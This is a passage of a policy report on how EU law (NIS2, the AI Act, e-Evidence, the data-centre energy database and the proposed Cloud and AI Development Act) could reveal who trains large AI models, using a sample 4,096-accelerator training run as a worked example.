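The regulation requires a provider to set up a unique identity for each user of its systems and link it to a single person, except for shared accounts that the provider has approved and documented. "User" includes any person or company with access, so the rule covers customers. An identity in this sense is a login. The provider has to know that two sessions belong to the same user, which helps it trace an intruder. It can do this without learning the user's legal name, and the regulation does not require it to check a passport or company registry.

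The background checks in the same regulation apply to employees and, in some cases, suppliers, but not to customers, such as a company that rents a cluster.

The provider must also keep an inventory of its systems and a register of the access rights it has granted. Together, these might show which account was using which cluster, but they stay with the provider. The authority can request documents to supervise cybersecurity, and it would struggle to use that power to obtain a list of everyone renting more than a thousand accelerators. India's CERT-In formally has a broader power.

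### Reporting an incident

Article 23 of NIS2 requires a company that suffers a significant incident to report it in stages. The company must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification with a first assessment within 72 hours, and a final report on the cause and the response within a month of that notification. India requires the first report within six hours.

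The Commission's regulation defines "significant" separately for the two kinds of company:

| Event | Cloud provider | Data-centre operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete outage | More than 30 minutes | Any length |
| Reduced service | More than an hour, for over 5% of EU users or over 1 million, whichever is smaller | More than an hour |
| Data compromised, attack suspected | Always | Always |
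| Data compromised, no attack suspected | If it affects over 5% of EU users or over 1 million, whichever is smaller | No separate test |
| Physical access to the building compromised | No separate test | Always |

Both must also report an incident that could cost them more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower.

These tests count users, not chips. If a fault slowed the sample customer's cluster for a day while thousands of smaller customers had normal service, the incident would affect well under 5% of users. Lost revenue might eventually make it reportable. The customer pays about $197,000 a day, so a provider that had to refund the full price would reach the €500,000 threshold after roughly three days.

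Theft is easier to classify. If hackers copied the customer's model from the provider's storage, the provider would probably have to report the theft as a suspected attack on stored data. The authority might then learn that a large model existed, but only as a result of the theft.

In May 2026 the national authorities agreed on common templates for these reports, and a later Commission act should make the templates mandatory, according to MLex's *EU cyber agencies back common cybersecurity incident reporting templates* (2026).

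Member states must set a maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for essential entities that fail to take the security measures or report incidents. For important entities, the maximum must be at least €7 million or 1.4%. A large cloud provider could face a far higher fine than the 5 million yuan (about $735,000) that China's fraud law allows. These amounts do not apply to failure to register, for which each member state sets its own penalty.

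### Countries without a law

Member states had until 17 October 2024 to pass national laws implementing NIS2, and many were late. Germany's took effect only on 6 December 2025, as Hessel and Schneider note in *Cybersecurity*. On 8 July 2026 the Commission referred Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's Court of Justice and asked for financial penalties, according to Hunton's *European Commission Refers Four Member States to CJEU Over NIS2 Transposition Delays*.

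The Dutch NIS2 law took effect on 15 August. It applies to an estimated 8,100 organisations plus government bodies, and gives no official grace period for late registration, according to Legal 500's *Dutch NIS2 Implementation Completed* (2026). In France, the National Assembly had only begun to examine its NIS2 bill by November, as Marchive reported in *NIS 2 est enfin arrivé à l'Assemblée* (2026).

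Ireland still had no law implementing NIS2 in late August and faced a possible penalty of €2.8 million plus daily fines, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines* (2026). This gap may be more serious than Ireland's size suggests, because Microsoft and Google both have their European headquarters in Dublin and a cloud provider answers to only one country. If that country is Ireland, no other member state can simply take over as the provider's main supervisor. The Commission's regulation applies directly throughout the EU, but it fills in the details of duties that national law imposes on companies, so it is unclear how much of it anyone could enforce against an Irish provider until Ireland passes its law.

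### The amendments proposed in 2026

On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed changes to NIS2, mainly to simplify it. The *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would expand ENISA's register from digital companies to all essential and important entities. ENISA would also receive the IP ranges, and companies would have two weeks instead of three months to report changes. A company hit by ransomware would have to tell the authorities, if they asked, whether it had paid and to whom.

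Many mid-sized cloud providers would face lighter supervision under the proposal, which would move "small mid-caps" from the essential category to the important one. This new class would cover companies with fewer than 750 staff and turnover or assets below set limits. Some specialist companies that rent out accelerators have few employees for the size of their clusters, but their revenue could still keep them in the essential category.

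None of the amendments would require cloud providers to identify their customers, and one could make it harder for a member state to impose that requirement itself. NIS2 currently sets a minimum, so a country may demand more security from its cloud providers if this is consistent with other EU law. The amendment would stop member states from adding to the Article 21 security measures wherever the Commission has set detailed requirements, as it has for cloud providers and data-centre operators. A government that wanted these companies to check customers' identities would probably have to require it under another kind of law, such as one against fraud.

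The amendments are unlikely to bind companies before 2028. Member states' officials planned to start reading through the amendments only at the end of May 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a progress report on the whole cybersecurity package. Ireland, which had not yet put the directive into its own law, then took over the Council's rotating presidency and the job of steering the talks. *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework* (Tar and Newman, 2026) gives a provisional timetable, with a committee vote in January 2027 and a full Parliament vote in March. Member states would then have a year to change their laws.

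### Domain owners have to be contactable

The identification rule in NIS2 applies to domain names. Article 28 requires companies that register domains to keep a database with each holder's name, email address and telephone number, and to have procedures for verifying that the data are accurate and complete. The companies must publish non-personal data, such as a company's name, and reply within 72 hours to lawful and justified requests for the rest.

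A recital in the directive, part of the explanatory text before the articles, suggests that companies should verify at least one means of contact. Depending on national law, someone with a working email address and an invented name might therefore pass the check.

NIS2 has no equivalent of its domain registration rule for cloud customers. Under NIS2, the sample company would have to give accurate contact details to register a domain for about €10 a year, but not to obtain a $17.7 million cluster. The articles on security, incident reporting and registration do not require a provider to collect or verify a customer's name.

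In practice, a provider would know a good deal about a customer of that size. It needs a contract and an address for tax purposes. EU sanctions also forbid it to provide resources to sanctioned people and companies, which is hard to obey without knowing who the customer is. But no rule sets a standard for these checks or specifies how long a provider must keep the results for cybersecurity purposes. Data-protection law also limits how much personal information the provider can collect and keep without a good reason.

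### The dispute over hosting companies

The EU came closest to a general identification rule for hosting during the negotiations on the Digital Services Act, its 2022 law on illegal content and online platforms. The Commission had proposed a "know your business customer" rule for online marketplaces, so that a buyer of a dangerous or counterfeit product could find out who had sold it.

Film and music companies, brand owners and other rights holders wanted to extend it to hosting companies, domain registrars and other intermediaries. They pointed out that counterfeit shops and pirate websites often run on rented servers rather than through a marketplace. An EU law of 2000 already required online businesses to publish their name and address, but dishonest ones ignored it, and their hosts had no duty to check.

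The extension failed, and the final law applies to platforms on which consumers can buy from traders, according to the European Parliament's summary. Parliament's own amendments asked for more information about traders, but only from these platforms, according to another Parliament summary. The wider version had therefore been dropped before Parliament settled its position for talks with member states.

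There seems to be no official explanation. Hosting companies and digital-rights groups had objected to the cost of checking so many customers, most of them harmless, and to the loss of anonymity for people such as bloggers and activists. The purpose of the rule was a further difficulty, and I suspect a decisive one.

It existed to protect consumers in a sale. A marketplace can see from the sale that its customer is a trader, while a hosting company often can't tell whether a rented server holds a shop, a hobby site or a company's payroll.

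The rule for marketplaces is fairly mild. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, they must collect a trader's contact details, identity document and payment account, and make "best efforts" to verify them. If the extension had passed in this form, a cloud provider would have had to collect and try to verify these details for the sample customer, because a company renting accelerators is a business customer. The provider would not have had to record how many accelerators the customer rented or why.

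### What police can obtain

Since 18 August 2026, the e-Evidence Regulation has let a prosecutor or judge in one member state directly order a service provider in another to hand over data. Previously, they usually had to ask the other country's authorities for help, which could take months. The provider normally has ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency. A provider that ignores an order can be fined up to 2% of its worldwide turnover.

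The regulation covers hosting and cloud services that have data storage as a defining part. A training cluster rented with storage for the data and the model should be covered, but a colocation operator that supplies only space and power probably isn't.

Investigators can get "subscriber data" for any criminal offence. This includes the customer's name, address, billing and payment data, and the type and duration of the service. For the sample customer, it could well include the invoice for 8.8 million chip-hours, from which an investigator could work out the maximum FLOP. A judge must approve orders for content, such as the stored model, and for most traffic data, and the offence must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years.

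All of this depends on what data the provider already has, because the regulation does not require companies to collect or verify anything and sets no general retention period. An investigator can order a provider to preserve existing data for 60 days, extendable by 30, but cannot recover a file that the provider deleted last year, which India's five-year rule would have required it to keep.

Investigators also need a criminal case to use these orders. Training a large model is not a crime, so nobody could use them to survey who is renting accelerators.

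### The AI Act's notice

The AI Act is the first law in force among those covered so far that makes someone tell the authorities about a large training run without being asked. That someone is the developer. (The Act calls the developer of a model its "provider", which has nothing to do with compute providers.)

The notice applies to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, that pose "systemic risk", meaning that they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer can argue that its model does not, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold or change the threshold itself. The research group Epoch AI has counted more than 30 models above the threshold, which once covered only a handful.

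The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. Developers usually know this before training ends, because they book computing power well in advance. The sample customer's run, at 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, would reach the threshold on day 71 of 90. Even if the company learned this only on day 71, its notice would be due on day 85, five days before the end of the run.

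Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a developer can estimate the total with the same calculation that gave the sample customer's figure. The developer need only believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%, so an honest estimate for the sample customer could come out just under 10^25.

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation that includes the computing resources used in training, the training time and the energy consumption, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Some open-source models below the systemic-risk level are exempt. The Act does not explicitly require the compute provider's name or the machines' location, though the documentation must cover "other relevant details" of the training.

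The Commission can also demand any further information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying. It could presumably ask for the cloud invoices and compare them with the declared total. If the sample company declared 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP, an invoice for 8.8 million chip-hours would imply a utilisation of 25%. That is low enough to justify more questions, but it would not prove the declared total false.

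### Dates after the 2026 amendments

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It delayed the rules for many "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models were not delayed and have applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market before August 2025, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

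### Whether the Act binds compute providers

The AI Act places no duty on a company merely for renting out computing power. The notice, the documentation and the Commission's requests for information all concern the developer. A cloud company that also develops models, as Google does, comes under these rules, but it reports only on its own models and not on its customers'.

The nearest exception is Article 25(4) of the AI Act, on high-risk systems. A company that supplies tools, services or components for such a system must agree in writing with the system's developer on what information and technical access it will provide. A recital mentions services for model training, so the article might cover some cloud contracts. But the cloud provider would give the information to the developer, which already knows what it is training, and not to the state. Under the 2026 amendments, the rules for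 the first group of high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027.

### Leaving the duty with developers

Asking the developer makes sense because it knows what the chips are doing and how efficiently they run. A compute provider has to estimate both, and for the sample customer its estimate could fall on either side of 10^25 FLOP.

A developer that splits training among several providers still has this duty, because it must add up the total compute. The duty also covers a company that trains on its own machines and so has no compute provider to ask.

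The weakness is that the Commission relies on developers to come forward. It can also designate a model it discovers by other means, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to one. These alternatives should work tolerably well once a model is on sale, because users and competitors will notice a very capable new model, and outsiders can estimate its training compute. They work much less well during training, because the Commission gets no list of large cloud customers to compare with the notices developers send it, and the annual energy figures that data centres report cover whole buildings.

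Some developers do not have to notify the Commission at all, because the AI Act applies only to models that a company places on the EU market, wherever it trained them. A developer that trained a model in Frankfurt and released it only in Asia would not have to send a notice, while one that trained in Texas and sold in Europe would. The Act also exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so a developer that had not decided whether to sell in Europe could argue that it did not have to notify the Commission yet.

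Reports from compute providers, as Egan and Heim proposed for the United States, could fill part of this gap. They could serve as a check on the developer's notice but would be a poor replacement for it, because providers would often misjudge the total compute. Under a lighter option, providers would verify and record the identities of their largest customers, and the Commission could request them when it suspected an undeclared run. The Commission currently has no such power over compute providers, and the e-Evidence Regulation would not help, because failing to send the notice is an administrative breach, not a crime.

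## European Union: the energy reporting database for data centres

The European Commission set up a database of large data centres in the EU to measure their energy and water use. Unlike the NIS2 register, it covers individual sites, including those a company runs only for itself. A developer that trains models in its own European data centre therefore has to report the site, but not the training it does there.

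The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires member states to make data-centre operators publish facts about every site with at least 500 kW of computing equipment. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details, created the database and binds operators directly. The first reports were due by 15 September 2024, and later reports are due by 15 May each year. Each report covers the previous calendar year, so if a training run ended in March 2026, its 2026 electricity use would be part of an annual total due in May 2027.

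The 500 kW threshold applies to the nominal power demand of the installed equipment, not the power the building could supply, so a large new hall with few servers can fall below it. The sample customer's servers have a nominal demand of about 5.2 MW, roughly ten times the threshold.

### What operators report and who sees it

The regulation lists 24 indicators, plus basic facts about the site. The European Commission plans to publish a label for each site from 2027. The last column of the table follows the draft in its *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026).

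| Reported for each site | Public under the 2024 rules | On the planned label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name, owner, operator and contact details | No | Name and operator |
| Municipality, type of site, opening date | Number of sites per country | Region, type and opening date |
| Floor area | No | No |
| Installed IT power | National total, and number of sites in each size class | Size class |
| Total energy use and energy used by IT equipment | National total, and average ratio of the two | The ratio, as a class from A to G |
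| Water use | National total, and average per unit of IT energy | Water per unit of IT energy, as a class from A to G |
| Waste heat reused | Average share | Whether the site is ready to supply heat |
| Renewable energy | Average share | Share by source |
| Server performance and storage capacity | No | No |
| Data traffic in and out | No | No |

The server performance figure is a poor guide to AI computing power. It comes from a server benchmark, and operators can look up the score by the part number of the CPU, the server's general-purpose processor. There is no field for accelerators. Operators also need only include servers installed since the regulation took effect.

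The Commission can see every entry, and each member state can see those for its own territory. The public sees only totals and averages. A country's averages for a type or size of data centre appear only if the group has at least three sites, but the regulation doesn't apply this safeguard to national totals. Croatia, Hungary, Latvia and Malta each had a single reporting site in the first round, so a national total for any of them would be that site's figure.

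The directive exempts data centres that serve only defence and civil protection. The 2024 regulation did not repeat the exemption, but the Commission's 2026 revision does. A commercial data centre with a defence ministry among its tenants still has to report.

### Results of the first round

The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), by consultants from EY, the Austrian research institute AIT and the Borderstep Institute, is the fullest account of the reports. By 20 June 2025 the consultants had 2023 data on 770 sites, or 35% of the 2,199 data centres they estimated were in the EU.

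| Country | Estimated data centres | Reporting | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Other 20 countries | 718 | 127 | 18% |

Germany accounts for 44% of the reports, partly because its own law requires them from 300 kW. Six countries supplied nothing usable. (Estonia sent figures for three sites, but as ranges.)

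The 35% is not a compliance rate, because the consultants could not tell how many of the 2,199 sites were above 500 kW. They took their estimates largely from Data Center Map, a directory in which operators list themselves. If many of the sites are smaller, compliance is higher than 35% suggests. On the other hand, 162 of the 770 reports were for sites that were below 500 kW or gave no usable power figure. The estimates are also uncertain. The same report elsewhere gives a German total of 529, which would lower Germany's share from 73% to 63%.

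Energy use also suggests that many of the biggest data centres were missing from the database. The reporting sites used an average of 19.8 gigawatt-hours each, or about 15 terawatt-hours in total. The International Energy Agency puts the consumption of all EU data centres at 68 terawatt-hours in 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges*. The reporting sites therefore account for just over a fifth of the total, though the comparison is rough because the years differ and the larger figure includes small sites.

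Some of the data can't be right. Installed IT power averaged 17,075 kW per site, while the median was 1,287 kW. The average would put the sites' total above 12 GW, about as much as the Greek technology site InfoCom gives for the entire EU in 2025. Yet their IT equipment used an average of 15.5 GWh a year per site, equivalent to a steady draw of only 1.8 MW. A few operators probably entered watts as kilowatts. The consultants suspected outliers and confusion over units in some of the averages, and people they interviewed said the figure for backup generators was far from reality.

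Blank fields were less common for the main indicators. About 97% of sites gave a valid figure for total energy and 94% for installed power, but only 73% did for waste heat temperature. "Valid" here means little more than that the field was filled in.

The consultants gave several reasons for missing reports. Germany and the Netherlands submitted data late, Ireland struggled to set up a collection system, and some operators had trouble uploading files. Colocation operators often lacked data on their tenants' machines or had contracts that stopped them from sharing it.

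That explanation leaves out fines. The 2024 regulation sets none, because the directive leaves penalties to the member states. An operator in a country that hadn't set up its own reporting scheme may have seen little risk in not reporting.

A second reporting round followed in 2025, and a third was due in May 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published a comparable analysis of either, so it is hard to say whether coverage has improved.

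### The dispute over confidentiality

Article 5 of the regulation requires the Commission and member states to keep all data on individual sites confidential. It also classifies the data as commercially sensitive under the EU's rules on access to documents and environmental information, which gives officials grounds to refuse public requests for it.

This clause was not in the first draft. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reported that the December 2023 version said only that the Commission would publish the data in aggregated form. Early in 2024, Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, each proposed the same article. The final text in March followed their proposal almost word for word. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* compared the documents and found that one of the regulation's recitals also borrowed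 from the proposals.

The public database would have shown only aggregates with or without the clause, but the clause protected the companies from requests for data on individual sites. Without it, a resident or journalist could have asked for one site's water use, and an official would have had to weigh the operator's interests against the public's. In early 2025, a senior Commission official emailed national authorities to remind them that they had to keep such data confidential.

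Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could breach EU transparency rules and the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam accepted that some data might deserve protection but wanted officials to decide case by case. Her objection seems the strongest, since the directive already lets operators withhold trade secrets, and a blanket rule would keep data confidential without anyone having to show that it contains a trade secret.

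Operators have reason to want confidentiality, because a competitor who knew a colocation site's installed power and energy use could estimate how full it was. If the site had one big tenant, the figures would also reveal that tenant's consumption. Microsoft said it supported more openness, with protection for confidential business information. The Commission replied that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal.

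According to sources close to the matter, Commission officials also feared that operators would stop reporting if the data became public. That is an odd reason for secrecy, since reporting is a legal duty and most operators did not report even when the data was kept secret. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from correcting mistakes. The Commission considers only 80% of the reported data accurate and reliable, and a grid engineer or local council might spot a figure that was wrong by a factor of a thousand.

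In May 2026, members of the European Parliament called on the Commission to scrap the clause (Pollet, 2026, *EU lawmakers push to scrap Microsoft-backed energy secrecy rule for data centers*). The Commission kept it in the version it adopted in September, with an exception for information shown on the new label.

### Public labels from 2027

The Commission adopted the rating scheme on 21 September 2026. Parliament and the Council then had two months to object, according to Mondaq's *Data Centres*. By early December, there was no public sign of an objection or of the regulation's entry into force.

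Under the scheme, the database will generate a label for every reporting site by 15 August 2027 and every year after that. The label grades two ratios from A to G. The first, power usage effectiveness, is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. A site with a ratio of 1.3 uses 0.3 kilowatt-hours on cooling and other overheads for every kilowatt-hour its IT equipment uses. A ratio of 1.15 or less is graded A, and a ratio above 1.9 is graded G. The second ratio is litres of water per kilowatt-hour of IT energy.

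Neither grade reflects a data centre's size, so a small server room and a huge AI cluster could both get an A. InfoCom notes that the scheme does not involve publishing each site's total electricity use.

The label's basic entries are more useful for finding large clusters. They would give the public a limited register of facilities, with each one's name, operator, region and size class. But the highest class is "over 10 MW", so a 12 MW site and a 500 MW site would fall in the same class. The March draft also replaces the municipality with a statistical region, which can have several hundred thousand inhabitants.

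The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026) also removed the data-traffic indicators from what the Commission receives, because some operators found them difficult to report and the label would not use them. Summaries of later versions do not mention restoring them. The indicators were a weak clue to AI training, because a training cluster uses a lot of power but sends little data out of the building.

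Operators of planned data centres will be able to join voluntarily using design figures, so the Commission may learn of some large projects before they open. According to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), the July draft also requires operators to measure IT energy at the rack. A colocation operator would then know more about each tenant's energy use, though it would still report one total.

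The Commission is now consulting on minimum performance standards, which it expects to adopt in the second quarter of 2027. DIGITALEUROPE's *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026) calls it premature to set them. The gaps in the first round of reporting partly support this view, although the group's own members could fill many of them. The ratings will also feed into the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, including its plans for data-centre acceleration zones.

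### Is it a register of AI compute?

The database is most useful for identifying large clusters when officials can see data for individual sites. With hardware like the sample customer's, a cluster of more than roughly 7,800 accelerators needs over 10 MW. Only 55 of the 770 sites in the first reporting round were above that level, including 22 in Germany and 16 in France. An official looking for the largest clusters could start with those 55 and check each year which had added tens of megawatts. National totals are a less reliable measure of this growth because they also rise when more operators start reporting.

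The official could also divide power by floor area. The median figures imply about 0.8 kW per square metre of computer room. If the sample customer put four servers in each rack and each rack took up 3 square metres, including its share of the aisle, its cluster would draw about 14 kW per square metre. A figure that high would strongly suggest accelerators, but it would not identify the chip model, and ordinary servers elsewhere in the building would lower the average.

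Whose name the official finds depends on who runs the building:

| Where the cluster is | Type in the database | Who reports | Who is not named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's own building | Enterprise | The developer | Nobody |
| A cloud provider's own building | Co-hosting | The cloud provider | The developer |
| Space in a colocation site | Colocation | The building's operator | The developer, and any cloud provider that rents the space |

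Colocation sites made up 54% of those reporting, so at most sites in the database the named operator does not own the main computers. The operator's report combines the servers and energy use of all tenants. The operator may collect tenants' figures through an anonymous system, and may estimate server performance for the whole site from equipment that accounts for 90% of the power demand of its new servers. A cloud company that leased an entire 40 MW building would still be a colocation customer, and the operator would not have to name it.

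Averaging over the year also hides short projects. If the sample company installed its own servers in a colocation site for 90 days, then removed them, they would add about 1.3 MW to the site's reported power instead of 5.2 MW. If it rented them from a cloud provider, the installed power would not change, because the servers would stay in place for the next customer. The company's 11 gigawatt-hours would be twice what the median site's IT equipment used in a year, but the site's total would not show whether the energy went to training or inference.

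The Commission could make the database more useful by checking it against the training-energy figures it can request from developers under the AI Act. If a developer claimed to have used 11 gigawatt-hours at a site whose operator reported 6 gigawatt-hours for the whole year, the Commission would know that at least one of the figures was wrong. The confidentiality clause would not prevent this comparison, but the Commission would first have to ask the developer where it trained the model.

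## European Union: sovereign cloud certification and the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The EU is working on two measures, neither of which is in force, that would have the state check cloud providers on behalf of their customers, mainly public bodies. They differ from customer identification rules, which make providers check their customers on behalf of the state. The first is a cybersecurity certificate for cloud services, known as EUCS, and the second is the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Commission proposed on 3 June 2026.

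### The unfinished certificate

In 2019 the Commission asked ENISA to design a voluntary certificate for cloud services. Assessors would check matters such as encryption, staff access and incident handling, and certify each service as "basic", "substantial" or "high". ENISA published a first draft in December 2020, but the EU has still not adopted the scheme.

The main obstacle to EUCS has been foreign law. Under the US Cloud Act of 2018, American authorities can order an American company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is on a server in Frankfurt. Drafts of EUCS from 2022 and 2023 would have reserved the top certification level for providers headquartered in the EU and immune from such orders. France, whose national certificate already had a similar rule, pushed for this with support from Italy and Spain. Seven other countries, including the Netherlands, Ireland and Sweden,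 wanted a political debate before the requirement went into a technical scheme. US trade groups called the requirement discriminatory.

A March 2024 draft dropped the immunity requirement. Eighteen European companies, including Airbus, Orange and Deutsche Telekom, then urged governments to restore it. Their argument had merit, because good security does not protect a company from a lawful order. A Microsoft France executive told a French Senate inquiry in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without French consent, although this had not happened so far. But a European-owned cloud that is immune from US orders may still be easier to hack, so a single grade covering both security and legal immunity would have been hard to interpret.

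According to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), the work on EUCS showed that cybersecurity must be distinguished from sovereignty, meaning freedom from foreign control. Work will resume on EUCS as a technical certificate, and the new Act would deal with foreign owners and foreign law.

### Four levels of assurance

The Commission says three companies from outside the EU control over 70% of the European cloud market, while EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. It worries that a foreign government could read public-sector data or have a service switched off.

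Under the proposal, public bodies would normally have to use cloud services recognised at one of four "Union assurance levels". Each country would identify the public activities that help preserve public order, in fields such as defence, policing, health and energy, and assign each one level 2, 3 or 4. The Commission could overrule an assignment it thought wrong. All other public activities would need level 1. Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) gives event management and tourism marketing as examples. The Commission expects only 1% of public services to need level 4, according to Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*.

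The criteria are in Annex II, part of the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026):

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who assesses the service | The provider | Independent auditor | Independent auditor | Independent auditor |
| Customer data | In the EU, unless the public body asks otherwise | As level 1 | As level 1 | Sensitive data always in the EU |
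| Staff | No citizenship rule | In the EU; EU citizens if the public body asks | EU citizens in the EU | EU citizens in the EU |
| Foreign control of the provider | Allowed | Allowed with safeguards | Banned, unless the Commission has approved the country | Banned |
| Foreign software | Allowed | Allowed, with a plan for replacing it | As level 2 | Banned if a foreign state or company effectively controls it |
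| EU cybersecurity certificate, once available | Not required | Substantial | Substantial | High |

The criteria exclude hardware, so a level 4 cloud could run entirely on Nvidia accelerators.

One Level 1 condition could exclude Chinese providers. A foreign-controlled provider must guarantee that its home country does not require it to report software vulnerabilities to the authorities before they are known to have been exploited. China has required such reporting since 2021, so Alibaba Cloud would probably not qualify for Level 1, even to host a tourism website.

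A public body could still buy an unrecognised service if no adequate recognised one existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. Public bodies that need large AI clusters might rely on these exceptions often, at least at first.

### How a provider gets recognised

1. For level 1, the provider assesses itself and publishes a statement that it meets the criteria. For levels 2 to 4, it hires an auditor and needs a positive opinion.
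2. It sends the statement or audit report, with the evidence, to the authority in the country where it has its main establishment. (Small and medium-sized providers skip this step at level 1, and their statements count throughout the EU automatically.)
3. The authority has 60 days to reject the application or draft a recognition. The clock stops if it asks for more information.
4. The authorities of the other member states have 60 days to examine the draft and the evidence. If none objects, the recognition is valid across the EU.
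5. If one objects and the first authority stands by its draft, the objector can refer the case to the Commission, whose decision is binding.

The Commission would list recognised services in a public repository and keep revocations visible there for five years. The repository would serve as a limited register of providers, covering only those seeking public-sector business. Providers without recognition could still rent accelerators to private developers.

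A single national authority would supervise each provider, as under NIS2. Without the review by other countries, a provider could base itself in the country with the most lenient authority.

The rules on auditors are a weaker point. Each provider chooses and pays its own auditor. The proposal bars fees that depend on the result, related consulting work within a year of the audit, and a second audit by the same firm within ten years, although the same firm may do the annual reviews. Auditors must have "proven expertise", but the text does not require formal accreditation. Eurosmart (2026), an association of digital security companies, wants the law to add accreditation and competence requirements so that assessments are comparable across countries.

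Providers that break the rules would face fines, but each member state would set the amounts. Authorities could also inspect premises, and customers could seek compensation for losses.

### What a provider must disclose

Annex III lists the evidence that auditors should request for levels 2 to 4. They can ask for more.

The auditor traces all direct and indirect shareholders up to the ultimate owners. The provider must give details of anyone with at least 5% of the capital or votes, including shareholders who together pass 5% through a voting agreement. It must also disclose special rights, such as a veto over share transfers.

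Control can come from sources other than shares, so the auditor also checks who appoints the board, what majority a decision needs, and whether any shareholder can block one. The provider hands over board minutes and discloses any lender or long-term supplier that has a say in its strategy because the provider depends on it. The provider must collect the same information from its subcontractors.

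The evidence on staff includes a list of the people who run the service, with employment contracts, payroll records and timesheets to show that they work in the EU. The auditor can check passports or identity cards where citizenship matters.

No EU rule requires a provider to ask its own customers for nearly this much information. A cloud company seeking level 3 would have to account for a 5% shareholder, but it could rent 4,096 accelerators to the sample customer without identifying that customer's owners.

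Equipment records are the most useful evidence for measuring AI capacity. Auditors should ask for an asset register, the street address of each site, and records that identify individual servers and their locations. If the sample customer's 512 servers belonged to the audited service, the file could include all of them, perhaps with purchase invoices showing the chip model. The file goes to the national authority and then to the authorities of the other member states.

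However, the file would cover only the audited service. A provider could keep a separate cluster for private developers and leave it out.

### Providers owned outside the EU

An American company could reach level 1 through an EU subsidiary. To reach level 2, it would have to show that its owners and their government cannot access customer data, interrupt the service or make it enforce foreign sanctions that EU or national law does not recognise.

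A provider with a US parent company may find Annex III hard to satisfy. It requires proof that the provider is "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with a foreign request for customer data, including encrypted data. A provider that gave its customer the encryption keys could still have to hand over the encrypted files. It would need a legal structure that prevents the parent from giving orders to the European staff, and US courts might still find that the parent controls the data.

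Level 3 normally requires freedom from foreign control, but under Article 18 the Commission can approve a country whose companies may then apply. The country must meet all of these conditions:

- The EU has formally found its protection of personal data adequate.
- It has no powers over the provider that conflict with EU rules on government access to non-personal data.
- It cannot force the provider to disrupt a service or apply sanctions that are not legitimate under EU or national law.
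- It does not obstruct the supply of the provider's most advanced technology.
- Its cloud market is open to EU companies, and its public contracts are open to them on equivalent terms.

The EU has found US data protection adequate, but only for companies that join a certification scheme, and the other conditions look difficult for the United States to meet. The Cloud Act and US sanctions law are obvious obstacles, and export controls on advanced chips might be another. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Cloud Act makes the stricter levels "difficult to reach", according to Mondaq. No foreign-controlled provider can reach level 4.

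### Acceleration zones and compute capacity

The Act is also meant to triple EU data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Every member state where companies are building data centres would have to designate at least one "acceleration zone" within six months of the law entering into force. Authorities would carry out environmental and planning assessments for the whole zone and issue a baseline permit, so each project would need extra permits only for what the baseline permit did not cover. Authorities would have 12 months to decide on a complete application.

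Officials would learn the location of new sites, and probably their planned power demand, from these applications. Member states would also have to study the zones' future energy needs at least every three years where this helped development. But a developer building outside a zone would use the ordinary procedures. No provision requires an applicant to name its future tenants.

Article 15 comes closer to a count of AI compute. The Commission would monitor the compute capacity available in the EU, the demand for data centres and the gap between them. According to the financial statement attached to the proposal, the Commission would measure installed IT load by country, utilisation rate, and total "general purpose and AI-optimised compute", partly in FLOPs.

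Article 15 gives the Commission a task and imposes no duty on companies, so operators would not have to supply any data for it. The financial statement lists only the Commission and national authorities as affected, and its table of who sends what data to whom has no entry for Article 15. The Commission plans to reuse existing data where it can.

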